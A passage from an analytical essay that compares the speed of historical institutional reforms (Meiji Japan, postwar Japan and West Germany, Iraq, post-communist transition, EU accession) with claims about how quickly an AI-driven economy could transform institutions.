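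A small committee could make these changes for a single year's conference without persuading the whole field. The changes have not stopped submissions from rising. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, up from about 800 at each of the previous two meetings.

The committee can decide who gets into the conference, but not how much a paper written largely by AI should count towards somebody's career. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty, which for now is only a request. It asks hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. If most departments agreed, young researchers could safely write fewer papers and understand them better. A researcher who does this while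 most departments still count publications may not get a job, much as a Chinese family that gave up footbinding while others continued risked having a daughter nobody would marry.

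## Rapid reform in Meiji Japan and under postwar occupation

People who reject premise 2 often point to Japan, which rebuilt its government and legal system twice, over about 30 years from 1868 and about five years from 1945. They also often cite West Germany's recovery after the Second World War. In each case, foreign models or foreign armies shaped the new rules. Roland would expect such transplants to fail often, yet both countries grew rich.

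How fast these reforms look depends on which date one counts. The law comes into force some time after the government decides on a reform, people may take longer to comply, and any effect on economic growth may come later still.

### Japan after 1868

The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, had governed Japan since the 1600s. In 1868 a group of samurai, the hereditary warrior class, overthrew them and took power in the name of the Emperor Meiji. The country was still divided into more than 250 domains, each with its own lord, taxes and soldiers. In August 1871 the new government called the lords to Tokyo and told them their domains were abolished. It had gathered several thousand troops in case they resisted, but it had also promised them generous incomes and taken over their debts, and none fought. Within months, appointed governors were running the prefectures that replaced the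 domains.

Other reforms became law almost as quickly but took much longer to put into practice. The government made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872. Parents had to pay fees and lost their children's help on the farm, and in some places crowds burned down the new schools. About 28 per cent of children were enrolled in 1873 and roughly half in 1890. Enrolment passed 90 per cent soon after 1900, about 30 years after the law.

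Conscription began in 1873, but the law exempted heirs, heads of households and anyone who could pay a large fee, so most young men avoided it at first. That year the government also replaced the old rice taxes with a cash tax of 3 per cent of the value of land, which it cut to 2.5 per cent in 1877 after farmers rioted. The tax required officials to measure every field in the country and establish who owned it, which they did not finish until 1881.

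The samurai had the most to lose from the reforms. They and their families made up about 6 per cent of the population, and their hereditary stipends took roughly a third of government spending. The government taxed the stipends, then offered to buy them out, and in 1876 forced all samurai to exchange them for bonds. The next year Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution, led a rebellion of discontented samurai in the south-west. The new conscript army took about eight months to defeat him, and the war cost most of a year's revenue. Until the government won, nobody could be sure that the reforms would last.

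Japan's leaders took longer over the constitution, which the emperor promised in 1881 and issued in 1889. It created an elected parliament, though only about 1 per cent of the population could vote. According to the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, cited in a Wilson Quarterly article, the constitution looked like parliamentary democracy but left real power with advisers behind the throne. Those advisers answered to the emperor, not to parliament.

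The civil code, which covers matters such as contracts, property and the family, took longer still. Officials began by translating French law in the 1870s, and the government published a code in 1890. Critics complained that it would destroy loyalty and respect for parents, so parliament postponed it. Even this government had to compromise on family life, and the revised code, which drew more on German law, kept the authority of the male head of the household. It came fully into force in 1898.

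### When growth rose

Japan's economy took more than a decade to respond to the Meiji reforms. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) point out in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that the government had carried out many of its most important reforms by 1875. But income per person grew by only 0.6 per cent a year between 1870 and 1885, and then by 1.4 per cent until 1900. In 1883, raw materials and other primary products still made up about 80 per cent of exports. The share of manufactured goods then tripled in 13 years, to around 60 per cent.

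Juhász and colleagues think Japan lacked technical knowledge in a form its people could read. In 1870, 84 per cent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. They were hard to translate because Japanese had no words for things like the telegraph, and readers would be lost if every translator invented a different one. The government solved this with dictionaries. Its translators built new words from Chinese characters that educated people already knew, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message".

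The Meiji government also paid for much of the translation of technical books. About three-quarters of the people who translated them between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government at some point. Translators had put only eight Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

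To test whether the books mattered, the researchers measured how closely the wording of each industry's manuals matched that of British patents. Cotton spinning, which relied heavily on the new machines, scored high and charcoal-making scored low. If access to written knowledge drove growth, high-scoring industries should have grown faster, but only where people could read about the technology. The researchers found this pattern in Japan, where an industry that scored one standard deviation higher increased its exports by an extra 12 percentage points a year. It appeared only from about 1890, and regions without such books did not show it on average.

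The test makes it less likely that Japan's growth was just a delayed effect of its new laws, because those laws would not obviously favour the industries that British patents described. It does not rule out other causes. Japan also ended a severe deflation in the mid-1880s and had a sounder currency afterwards. Its government had also hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. The researchers describe access to technical knowledge as possibly necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient.

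The Japanese state deliberately created a shared technical vocabulary, which is a kind of convention, in about 20 years. This gives some support to the view that governments can speed up such changes. But the growth that followed was very slow by the standards of an AI takeoff. Income per person grew by 1.4 per cent a year, a rate at which it takes about 50 years to double.

### What Japan already had in 1868

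A defender of premise 2 can reply that Japan's reforms only looked fast because generations of earlier change had prepared its people for them. By a common estimate, more than 40 per cent of boys and about 10 per cent of girls were getting some schooling outside the home when the Tokugawa shogunate fell. Merchants in Osaka had traded rice futures since the early eighteenth century. Most samurai had long ago stopped fighting and worked as officials, so the Meiji government could draw on thousands of experienced administrators.

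Preparation for the technical translations also began under the old regime. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate soon founded an Institute of Barbarian Books, which published the first English-Japanese dictionary in 1862. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first modern cotton mill, started work before the dictionary existed. He relied on an English book that took a year to translate into Dutch, which he could read. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord hired him as an adviser.

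Economists disagree about how far the Tokugawa economy had advanced. Juhász and colleagues cite one estimate that income per person grew by 0.26 per cent a year from 1721 to 1874, or almost 50 per cent over the whole period. Another economist doubts this estimate because there is no direct evidence of growth in industry and services. On either view, Japan was still poor in the 1870s and had been falling further behind north-western Europe.

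The objection is partly right, because a country without schools or officials is unlikely to copy the Meiji reforms in 30 years. But China also had widespread markets and a much older tradition of government by educated officials, and it industrialised far later, so preparation alone was not enough. Long preparation also doesn't mean that the next reform has to take as long. Rich countries today have far better schools and courts than Japan had in 1868. If such preparation makes fast reform possible, they start from a better position, although they did not build these institutions with AI in mind.

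### The occupation of Japan

After Japan surrendered in 1945, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters governed the country through the existing Japanese ministries. When a cabinet committee proposed only modest changes to the 1889 constitution, MacArthur told his own staff to write a new one. According to Japan's National Diet Library, the staff met on 4 February 1946, finished the final draft of 92 articles on 12 February and gave it to the Japanese government the next day, and the cabinet decided in effect to accept it on 22 February.

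Drafting was the shortest part of the process. Parliament debated the text for months and added provisions, including a right to a minimum standard of living. The emperor issued the constitution on 3 November 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947, according to Project Gutenberg's *The Constitution of Japan, 1946* (1946). From then on the cabinet answered to parliament. Some of the new rules took longer to have an effect, and the Supreme Court did not strike down a statute passed by parliament until 1973.

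The Americans who wrote Japan's postwar constitution consulted a draft by a private group of Japanese scholars, and Japanese voters and politicians remembered the party governments of the 1920s. Even with these advantages, the constitution has an unusually good record for a text that foreigners wrote in nine days, since nobody amended it in its first 75 years.

Land reform changed daily life for more people. Before the war, tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's cultivated land and often paid about half their crop as rent. Under a law of October 1946, the government bought all the land that absentee landlords rented out. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land in most of the country, and the government bought the rest. It sold the land to the tenants who farmed it. Village committees, on which tenants held half the seats, decided which fields would change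 hands. By 1950 the tenanted share had fallen to around 10 per cent, according to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*.

Inflation made the reform harsher for landlords than its written terms. The government had fixed land prices in the autumn of 1945, when it paid 150 yen for 150 kilograms of rice. By 1950 it paid more than 6,200 yen for the same amount. A tenant could then buy an average rice field for about 5 per cent of the value of its annual crop, so landlords lost their property for almost nothing. Many sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the reform.

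The effect on growth is much less certain. In *Tillers of Prosperity*, Kitamura (2022) compared municipalities where the reform had left different shares of land with owner-farmers. They differed little until the late 1950s, when cheap power tillers went on sale. After that, where owner-farmers held more of the land, farmers bought more tillers and more young people left for the cities. In an earlier version, Kitamura (2018) estimated that this movement of workers raised GDP between 1955 and 1974 by an amount equal to about 12 per cent of GDP in 1974.

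Other economists see no benefit. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, concludes that farming grew after the war for reasons other than the reform, perhaps because farmers knew more and could get fertiliser again. *The Fable of Land Reform* argues that the reform slowed the growth of farm productivity. On its account, leasing had been a cheap way for investors to finance farmers, because a landlord could evict a tenant who did not pay more easily than a lender could recover a loan. The transfer of land clearly took about three years, but economists disagree about whether it helped or hurt output and about when any effect began.

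### West Germany's new money and old officials

The currency reform of June 1948 in the western zones of Germany may be the fastest successful reform in any of these cases. Years of price controls and worthless banknotes had left shops there almost empty, and many people traded in cigarettes. The Americans printed new notes in the United States and shipped them over in secret. On Sunday 20 June, people queued for their first 40 Deutschmarks each. Ludwig Erhard, who directed economic policy in the American and British zones, lifted many price controls at about the same time. By Monday the shop windows were full of goods that owners had been holding back.

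Recorded industrial output rose by about 50% in the second half of 1948. Economic historians disagree about how much of this was new production, because firms had hidden some of their earlier output from the authorities and the recovery had already begun in 1947. The change also hurt many people. Savers lost more than 90% of their money, prices rose, and millions of workers struck for a day that November.

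West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, took a little longer. The western Allies asked the heads of the German states for one in July 1948. German delegates worked on it from September, and it came into force the following May. They reused large parts of the constitution of 1919 and tried to correct its weaknesses. For example, parliament could no longer dismiss a chancellor without choosing a successor. The delegates finished within a year partly because they were revising a constitution they had seen fail.

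The Allies found it far harder to change who held office. In *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) describe denazification, the campaign to remove Nazis from public life and re-educate the population. It affected about a quarter of people in the American zone. But the occupiers soon needed experienced staff, and by 1948 more than 80 per cent of the civil servants they had dismissed had their jobs back. In Bavaria, 94 per cent of judges and prosecutors in 1951 were former Nazis. Support for the programme among Germans in the American zone fell from 57 per cent in 1946 to 17 per cent in 1949.

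Attitudes lasted even longer. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses surveys from 1996 and 2006 of Germans' views about Jews. It counts people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with roughly 4 per cent of all respondents. Age alone can't explain the difference, because people born earlier were less likely to hold such views. The effect was strongest in districts where voters had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914.

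Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The Nazis ruled for only 12 years, so a government can quickly change what children believe if it controls their schools and youth clubs. Yet some of the children they taught still held the same beliefs 50 or 60 years after the regime fell. Anti-Semitism declined partly because people who grew up later were less likely to share it, and that kind of change takes as long as a human life.

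Denazification might have worked better if the Allies had done it differently. Voigtländer and Voth found less anti-Semitism in the former British and Soviet zones than in the American and French ones, even after controlling for how people had voted before the Nazis took power. They think the Americans caused resentment by punishing many minor offenders quickly while serious cases waited. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four zones and they also differed in religion and much else.

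### Olson's argument about defeat

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for why the defeated countries did so well. He argued that stable societies slowly accumulate lobbies, cartels and professional bodies that protect their members at everyone else's expense. A small group with a lot to gain can organise more easily than a large public whose members each lose a little. These groups block new methods and delay decisions. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation destroyed many of them in Germany and Japan, whereas Britain kept its own and grew more slowly.

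Japanese land reform fits the theory well. Officials in the agriculture ministry had wanted to strengthen tenants' rights since the 1920s, but landlords and their allies in parliament stopped them. After 1945 the landlords faced an occupying army and could do little to resist except sue. In the 1870s the Meiji government had dealt with the samurai in a similar way, by paying them off and then defeating those who rebelled.

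But such groups can return quickly, as they did in Germany. The Americans abolished most licensing of craft trades in their zone around the start of 1949, so a baker or carpenter could open a business without a master's certificate. The craft associations campaigned against this, and in 1953 West Germany restored the requirement throughout the country. The West German economy still grew very fast. Germany and Japan both had skilled workers but had lost much of their capital, and an economy in that position can grow quickly as it rebuilds, whatever has happened to its lobbies.

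If Olson was right, premise 2 may hold best in the countries that lead in AI. The United States has not suffered a comparable defeat, and its doctors, lawyers and other licensed professions have had a long time to organise. Rules about who may prescribe a drug are the kind Olson expected such groups to defend.

### Iraq after 2003

The occupations of Japan and West Germany are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how occupations usually turn out. Some American officials had both in mind when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. The occupation authority under Paul Bremer issued its orders at least as fast as MacArthur had. In May it banned senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs and dissolved the army, which put several hundred thousand armed men out of work. In September it opened most of the economy to foreign owners.

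These orders removed the old ruling group, which should help reform under Olson's theory, but that group had also run the ministries and kept order. Many former officers joined the insurgency. Foreign investors mostly stayed away because the country was too dangerous, so the new investment law had little effect for years.

An Iraqi committee wrote a permanent constitution in the summer of 2005, and about 79 per cent of voters approved it that October. Most Sunni Arabs opposed it, and in two provinces more than two-thirds of voters rejected it. A third such province would have defeated it. Within months the country was in a civil war. The constitution survived, and Iraqis have held regular elections under it, but 15 years later parliament still had not created the upper house the constitution requires.

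Between October 2003 and January 2004, Iraqis smoothly exchanged old banknotes for new ones across almost the whole country, and the new currency held its value. Replacing money seems to be easier than replacing a political order, even in a country close to civil war, because people need only believe that others will accept the notes.

### What the French left behind in Germany

French armies imposed reforms on parts of Germany between the 1790s and 1815. They abolished the guilds, which had controlled who could practise a trade, ended many of the nobility's privileges, and brought in the French civil code, under which everyone was equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) examines whether these areas later grew faster than parts of Germany that the French had not ruled, using the share of people living in towns as a measure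 of prosperity.

By 1850 there was no sign of a benefit. Gains appeared by 1875 and were larger by 1900. By then, an area that the French had ruled for 19 years was about 12 percentage points more urban than it would otherwise have been. The estimates for single years are not statistically significant, although those for the years after 1800 are close to significant when taken together. Acemoglu and Cantoni suggest that open markets mattered most once industrial technology began to spread in the second half of the nineteenth century.

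An occupier can impose a law for a few years, but the law needs local support to last after the occupier leaves. Some rulers reversed the French reforms as soon as the French left. In Hanover, where the old dynasty returned, the guilds regained their powers in 1815 and kept them until 1869. The French code survived in the Rhineland because a new class of businessmen wanted to keep it and Prussia, which took over the region, let them.

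Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, dispute both the dates and the conclusion of the original study. They corrected 31 of its 57 reform dates. In the original data, reforms had been in force by 1850 for an average of 32 years in the occupied areas and only 16 in the unoccupied areas of western Germany. With the new dates, the averages were 33 and 28.5 years, a much smaller difference with which to explain later growth. They argue that coal mining, which expanded after 1840, explains that growth better.

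They also doubt that short occupations changed how people behaved. Only about 5 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years. When the government of Berg, a French satellite state, tried to abolish landlords' commercial privileges in 1811, officials and landlords ignored the decree.

Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, looked at more detailed data from Prussian counties. The French had ruled mostly in western Prussia, which was already more industrial than the east before they came. After allowing for this and other regional differences, Edwards found no evidence that French rule had helped by the late nineteenth century. Prussia's own reforms were slow too. It formally abolished serfdom in 1807, after losing to Napoleon, but landlords could still demand labour from some peasants until about 1850.

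The French case is therefore weak evidence that imposed reforms raise growth, but stronger evidence that a law can take decades to have its intended effect.

### The four dates compared

| Reform | Decision | Law in force | Working in practice | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory schooling in Japan | 1872 | 1872 | About 1900 | Hard to separate from other causes |
| Land tax in Japan | 1873 | 1873 | 1881 | Growth rose from about 1885, for several possible reasons |
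| Land reform in Japan | 1945–46 | 1946 | 1950 | Late 1950s, if at all |
| Japan's postwar constitution | February 1946 | May 1947 | 1947 for the cabinet, later for the courts | No good estimate |
| Currency reform in West Germany | 1947–48 | June 1948 | Within days | Within months, but the size is disputed |
| Iraq's constitution | 2005 | 2006 | Only in part | No clear effect |
| French reforms in the Rhineland | 1790s | 1795–1804 | By about 1815 | After 1850, if at all |
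| Abolition of serfdom in Prussia | 1807 | 1807 | About 1850 | Hard to separate from other causes |

Premise 2 is false if it means that every important institution takes generations to change. Japan transferred most of its rented farmland in about three years, and West Germans switched to a new currency in a few days. But getting nearly all Japanese children into school took about 30 years, and freeing the last Prussian serfs took about 40.

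Much of the difference in speed comes from how many people had to do something new and whether anyone with power could block the change. A currency reform requires very little of each person. Compulsory schooling required thousands of newly trained teachers, and parents willing to give up their children's labour. On this evidence, a government that overcame doctors' opposition could, within a few years, change who may prescribe a drug. Training hospital staff to work in a new way would probably take longer.

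The fast reforms also happened under unusual governments. The Meiji leaders had won a civil war and did not face an elected parliament until 1890, and MacArthur never had to face Japanese voters. These reforms show how fast institutions can change when a government can override its opponents, which most democracies cannot do in peacetime.

Even under those conditions, growth usually took time to speed up. In Japan, it sped up about 15 years after the first Meiji reforms. That is far less than the several generations in premise 2, but much longer than the single year in which *AI 2027* predicts superintelligent AI will transform industry.

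## Reform after communism

Between 1989 and 1991, communist governments lost power across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and almost 30 countries began to replace central planning with markets. Unlike MacArthur or the early Meiji government, many of their leaders had to win elections during the reforms, so these countries are a better guide to how fast an elected government can change institutions in peacetime.

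Under central planning, officials set prices, told factories what to make and banned most private business. In *Post-Communist Transition* (2002), Leszek Balcerowicz, who designed Poland's reforms as finance minister, divides reform into removing the old controls and building the institutions that markets need, such as courts that enforce contracts. Governments could remove many controls by decree, but building institutions took longer because they had to train judges and bank inspectors.

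### Poland, Russia and Estonia

Poland's first government under a non-communist prime minister took office in September 1989, with inflation out of control. Parliament passed Balcerowicz's main laws in the last days of December, and they took effect on 1 January 1990. According to Country Studies' *Marketization and Stabilization*, the programme freed almost all prices, ended most subsidies, let people set up private businesses and made the currency convertible within the country. It also held down wages. Making so many changes at once became known as "shock therapy" or a "big bang".

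Prices in Poland rose by almost 80 per cent in January 1990, but by March inflation was down to about 5 per cent a month and there were goods in the shops. The government had expected industrial output to fall by 5 per cent that year, but it fell by about 25 per cent. Ownership changed much more slowly than prices. Poland kept many of its large state firms for years, and much of its early growth came from new private businesses.

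Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992. Prices more than tripled that month and rose about 26-fold over the year, which wiped out most people's savings. Yegor Gaidar, who led the reforms, tried to cut state spending, but the central bank kept lending to loss-making factories, and Gaidar lost office in December. Privatisation went ahead anyway. From October 1992 citizens could collect vouchers and exchange them for shares in state firms, and by mid-1994 about 15,000 medium-sized and large firms had been privatised. Managers and workers usually got most of the shares in their own firm, so the same people often ran it in much the same way.

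Estonia became independent in August 1991 and replaced the rouble with its own currency, the kroon, over three days in June 1992. The central bank could issue kroons only if it held enough gold or foreign currency to back them, so the government could not print money to rescue failing firms. A new government under Mart Laar abolished almost all tariffs and introduced a flat income tax in 1994. Inflation fell from over 1,000 per cent in 1992 to about 90 per cent in 1993.

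### China's two price tracks

China started reforming in 1978, under a Communist Party that stayed in power. As Roland describes, officials tried breaking up collective farms in some provinces before doing so nationwide. They later introduced a "dual-track" system in industry. The state froze each firm's existing plan, including the goods it had to deliver and the supplies it received at low planned prices. The firm could sell anything extra at market prices.

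Suppose a steelworks has to deliver 1,000 tonnes under the plan at 600 yuan a tonne, and can sell anything beyond that at the market price of 1,200. When its managers decide whether to make one more tonne, they consider the market price, just as a private company would. The customers entitled to the first 1,000 tonnes still get them at 600 yuan a tonne, so they lose nothing. The frozen plan also matters less as the economy grows. If output rises by 10 per cent a year, the plan's share falls to about half after seven years and about a quarter after 15.

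Lau, Qian and Roland argue in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that such reforms can help some people without hurting anyone, provided the original plan is achievable and the state keeps enforcing it. Without enforcement, the steelworks would stop delivering steel for 600 yuan and sell all of it for 1,200. By 1991 the Soviet government could no longer make factories obey its plan, so Russia probably could not have copied China even if its leaders had wanted to.

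Bramall objects in *Chinese Transition Paths* that the system made some people rich at others' expense. Anyone with the right connections could buy goods at the planned price and resell them at the market price, which in the example would earn 600 yuan a tonne without producing anything. Anger at officials who did this contributed to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

### How far output fell

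Output fell in all 25 countries that the IMF (2000) reviewed, by an average of more than 40 per cent at the lowest point. The table uses official figures, and those for 2000 come from Balcerowicz.

| Country | Lowest output, compared with 1989 | Output in 2000 (1989 = 100) | Year output regained its 1989 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 18% lower (1991) | 127 | 1996 |
| Hungary | 18% lower (1993) | 104 | 2000 |
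| Estonia | More than a third lower (1994) | 83 | About 2003 |
| Russia | About 45% lower (1998) | 63 | About 2007 |
| Ukraine | About 60% lower (1999) | 42 | Not by 2014 |

China had no such slump, and its economy grew by more than 8 per cent a year for two decades.

The official figures probably exaggerate the losses elsewhere. Shleifer and Treisman (2014), in *Normal Countries*, point out that communist statistics counted unwanted goods and unfinished buildings as output. They cite an estimate that cuts in such output account for half of the early slump. Critics reply that a lower starting point makes almost any later result look like a success. In any case, many people suffered badly. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments set up in 1991 to invest in these countries, published poverty estimates in its *Transition Report 1999*. The share of people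 below national poverty lines rose from 4 per cent in 1987–88 to 45 per cent in 1993–95. Some households hid part of their income, which made the increase look larger than it was.

Poland's economy was growing again about two years after its reforms, while Japan's growth took about 15 years to speed up after the first Meiji reforms. But even China grew at less than half the 19 per cent a year that Christiano's "slow takeoff" would require. These countries were mostly adopting technology that already existed, so we can't infer from their growth rates how fast an economy could grow with much better AI.

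### The case for speed

Balcerowicz argues that the fall of communism gave governments a short period in which they could pass reforms that voters and interest groups would normally resist. Once ordinary politics returned, people who expected to lose from further reform had time to organise. On this view, a government that waits for a better plan may never get to carry it out.

Hellman (1998) argues in *Winners Take All* that the main threat to reform came from people who had already gained from it. Economists had expected reform to make life worse before it made life better, and voters to respond by throwing out the reformers and reversing their work. Voters did throw out many reformers, and Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997. But the new governments mostly kept the reforms, and the World Bank's scores for economic liberalisation show only two declines between 1989 and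 1994, both slight.

Hellman argues that partial reform was the more serious obstacle. Suppose a government lets companies export oil freely but keeps the domestic price far below the world price. An oil manager can then make a fortune by buying at home and selling abroad. Freeing the domestic price would end this trade, so the manager has both a reason to block that reform and the money to do it. Hellman compares four groups of countries.

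| Extent of reform | Fall in output from 1989 to 1993–94 | Rise in income inequality (Gini index) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 19% | 18% |
| Upper intermediate | 35% | 43% |
| Lower intermediate | 43% | 53% |
| Slow | 28% | 30% |

Partial reformers did worst on both measures, though Hellman notes that this does not prove partial reform was the cause. Similarly, in a survey of more than 3,000 firms for the EBRD's 1999 report, managers in partly reformed countries complained more about how the state treated business than managers in either the most or the least reformed countries. Hellman helped to run that survey, so it is not entirely independent support.

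Shleifer and Treisman followed output for much longer. They sorted countries by how fast their EBRD reform scores rose in the first three years. The scores ran from 1, for little change from central planning, to 4.33, for the standards of an advanced market economy, according to the EBRD's *Transition indicators methodology 1989-2014*. A country had to gain about 1.3 points to count as a "radical" reformer. Over 21 years, the typical gradual reformer lost about 40 per cent more output than the typical radical one before recovering, and the typical slow reformer lost 140 per cent more. Radical reformers did slightly worse than gradual ones in the first three years, and the gradual reformers eventually caught up.

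### The case for going slowly

The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Shleifer and Treisman quote, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2002, writing that "the tortoise has won again". Stiglitz and other gradualists argue that markets work badly without institutions to support them. If a country sells its factories before it has working courts, the new owners may strip out the machinery and sell it.

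Russia's experience gives them some support. Its privatisers hoped that private owners would demand good courts to protect their property. But the richest owners found that political connections protected them well enough, according to a review of 25 years of reform by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The review still favours fast reform, and finds no country that built good institutions first and freed its markets afterwards. The leaders of Belarus and Uzbekistan promised to take that approach, but their institutions remained among the worst in the region.

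Roland makes a different argument for going slowly, which is that nobody knows in advance which institutions will suit a particular country. Mistakes are easy to undo when the experiments are small. A province can give land back to the collective if a trial fails, but a government can't easily take back 15,000 privatised firms. Some of Russia's privatisers wanted privatisation to be hard to undo, because they feared that the communists would return to power and reverse everything else.

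A government should make a reform hard to reverse if it worries more about its opponents than about its own mistakes. In 1990 Poland's reformers could look at working market economies in western Europe. No country yet has an economy run largely by AI, so Roland's case for experiments seems stronger for AI than it was for Polish price reform.

### Why the comparison is difficult

The results depend partly on which countries count as fast. Shleifer and Treisman class Russia as a radical reformer, whereas the Cato Institute calls it an "aborted big-bang" because its government abandoned or reversed some reforms. Hungary also counts as radical on Shleifer and Treisman's measure, but Hellman says its government chose a gradual approach over a radical one.

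The scores are also biased. The EBRD's economists assigned them by judgement, and Myant and Drahokoupil (2012), in *Transition Indicators of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development*, argue that the scores measure liberalisation and private ownership more than whether a country has a successful modern economy. Many people in the debate have a stake in it. Balcerowicz is defending his own programme, and Shleifer advised the Russian government on privatisation.

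Countries also started from different positions. In 1990 Poland already sent almost half of its exports to western Europe, but Estonia sent 98 per cent of its exports to other Soviet republics and lost much of that trade when the Soviet economy collapsed. China had huge numbers of farmers who could produce more as soon as they controlled their own land, while far fewer Russians worked in farming. War made some results worse. Hellman calculates that output across the region fell by an average of 17 per cent in 1992, but by 14 per cent excluding the countries at war.

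Good starting conditions may have made rapid reform possible as well as making it work. The EBRD found that countries with severe economic problems at the start had more trouble adopting rapid reforms. Wyplosz (2000), in *Ten Years of Transformation*, concludes that many of the arguments for a big bang had proved right, but that the choice depended on what was feasible. Estonia, however, reformed quickly from a poor starting position and recovered sooner than Russia or Ukraine.

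The evidence shows that slower reform did not spare people in the former Soviet bloc much pain. It can't show how much of Poland's success came from speed. China shows that gradual reform can work very well under a government strong enough to control it.

### Joining the European Union

Countries that wanted to join the European Union (EU) had to adopt rules that outsiders had written, as Japan did under occupation, but unlike Japan they could abandon the process at any time. The rules came to about 80,000 pages and covered subjects from competition law to slaughterhouses. Poland applied in 1994, negotiated from 1998 to 2002 and joined in 2004 along with seven other formerly communist countries. Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007.

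Most governments considered EU membership valuable enough to accept unpopular reforms. In 1998 the EU warned Slovakia that it might drop out of the first group of new members, and partly for this reason, voters replaced the government that autumn. But the prospect of membership can't explain all of the reforms. The Cato Institute points out that the Baltic states had already made far-reaching changes by the time they entered the accession process in 1995.

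Borrowed laws often fail, as earlier sections described, but EU law had several advantages. The EU provided money and advice, and its officials checked every year whether each country had the staff to enforce the new rules. The EU also allowed extra time where a law required construction. Poland got until 2015 to comply fully with the rules on urban waste water treatment, because it had to build the plants first.

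The EU lost much of this influence once countries joined, since it can withhold money from a member but can't expel it. Hungary's governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and passed a new constitution within about a year. It then used its majority to weaken the courts and other checks on its power. From 2015 Poland's government took control of the constitutional court and the body that nominates judges. A new Polish government promised in 2023 to restore independent courts, but the president blocked its main bills. In both countries, governments took a few years to weaken institutions that had taken more than a decade to build.

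Economic reform has stalled more often than it has reversed. The EBRD's *Transition Report 2010* found very few reversals, even after the financial crisis. Its *Transition Report 2013* reported that reform had stagnated since the mid-2000s and that the EBRD had lowered more reform scores since 2010, particularly in EU countries.

### What took longest

Governments freed prices in a day, and markets adjusted within months. Estonia replaced its currency in a weekend, and Russia transferred the ownership of thousands of firms in under two years. Banks took longer because they had to find staff who could judge whether a borrower would repay. Under central planning, they had mostly passed on money as the plan required. Courts faced a similar problem, since most countries had to keep the judges and officials they had inherited. According to Balcerowicz, only East Germany could replace its officials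 on a large scale, because it could bring in West Germans.

The Cato Institute used the EBRD's scores to compare these two kinds of change. By 2010 the Baltic states had the highest possible score for freeing prices and trade and selling small firms. For banking, competition policy and how large firms were run, they averaged 3.54 after almost 20 years, only about three-quarters of the way from the lowest score, 1, to the standards of an advanced economy. Competition policy still lagged across the region in the EBRD's *Transition Report 2015-16* (2015).

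Trust recovered even more slowly. According to Shleifer and Treisman, around 2010 people in post-communist countries trusted their governments less than people in other countries with similar incomes did, but trusted other people about as much. East Germans showed the reverse pattern. Given both patterns, it isn't safe to assume that trust in institutions always recovers first.

Corruption was still common, but no longer unusually so. In surveys from 2010 to 2013, 23 per cent of people who had dealt with officials in the average post-communist country said they had paid a bribe in the past year, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere. Georgia showed that bribery can also fall quickly. After protesters overthrew its president in 2003, the new government dismissed the entire traffic police, whose officers were notorious for demanding bribes, and hired new officers at much higher pay. Georgia rose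 from 134th place in 2004 to 51st in 2012 in Transparency International's ranking of perceived corruption. Several other countries in the region had similar revolutions, but the Cato Institute found no comparable success in any of them.

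## Whether crises speed up institutional change

Many of the fast reforms in Japan, Germany and eastern Europe followed a military defeat or the fall of a regime. If lesser emergencies have the same effect, premise 3 of the slow-takeoff argument is doubtful, because a fast-moving technology would probably cause some emergencies. Tests on large numbers of countries have mostly not supported the view, which many economists used to hold, that crises bring reform.

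### Waiting for the other side to pay

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) examines why governments put off reforms that nearly everyone agrees are necessary. Its main example is a government that prints money to cover its deficit. Everybody suffers from the inflation and knows that taxes will have to rise, but each group hopes that another will pay most of them. Each group knows how much the inflation hurts its own members but can only guess how much it hurts its rivals, so every group holds out. This model, called a war of attrition, comes from biology, where it describes two animals fighting over a prize until one gives up.

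In a simplified version, a group gives in when

*c* = *p* × *G*,

where *c* is what another month of holding out costs it, *p* is the chance that the other side gives in during that month, and *G* is how much better off the group would be if the other side gave in first. Suppose the new taxes come to 100 billion dollars and the side that gives in has to pay 70 billion of them. *G* is then 40 billion. If holding out costs a group 1 billion a month, it will wait as long as it sees more than a 2.5 per cent chance that its rival is about to give in. If inflation gets worse and the cost rises to 4 billion, it needs a chance of more than 10 per cent. A crisis can therefore end the stalemate without changing anyone's mind about who ought to pay.

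How the two sides divide the bill also matters. If the loser had to pay 90 billion, a chance of just 1.25% would be enough to keep a group waiting at the original cost. If they split the bill equally, neither would have a reason to wait. Compensating the losers should therefore speed up reform, as the Meiji government seems to have understood when it offered the feudal lords generous incomes.

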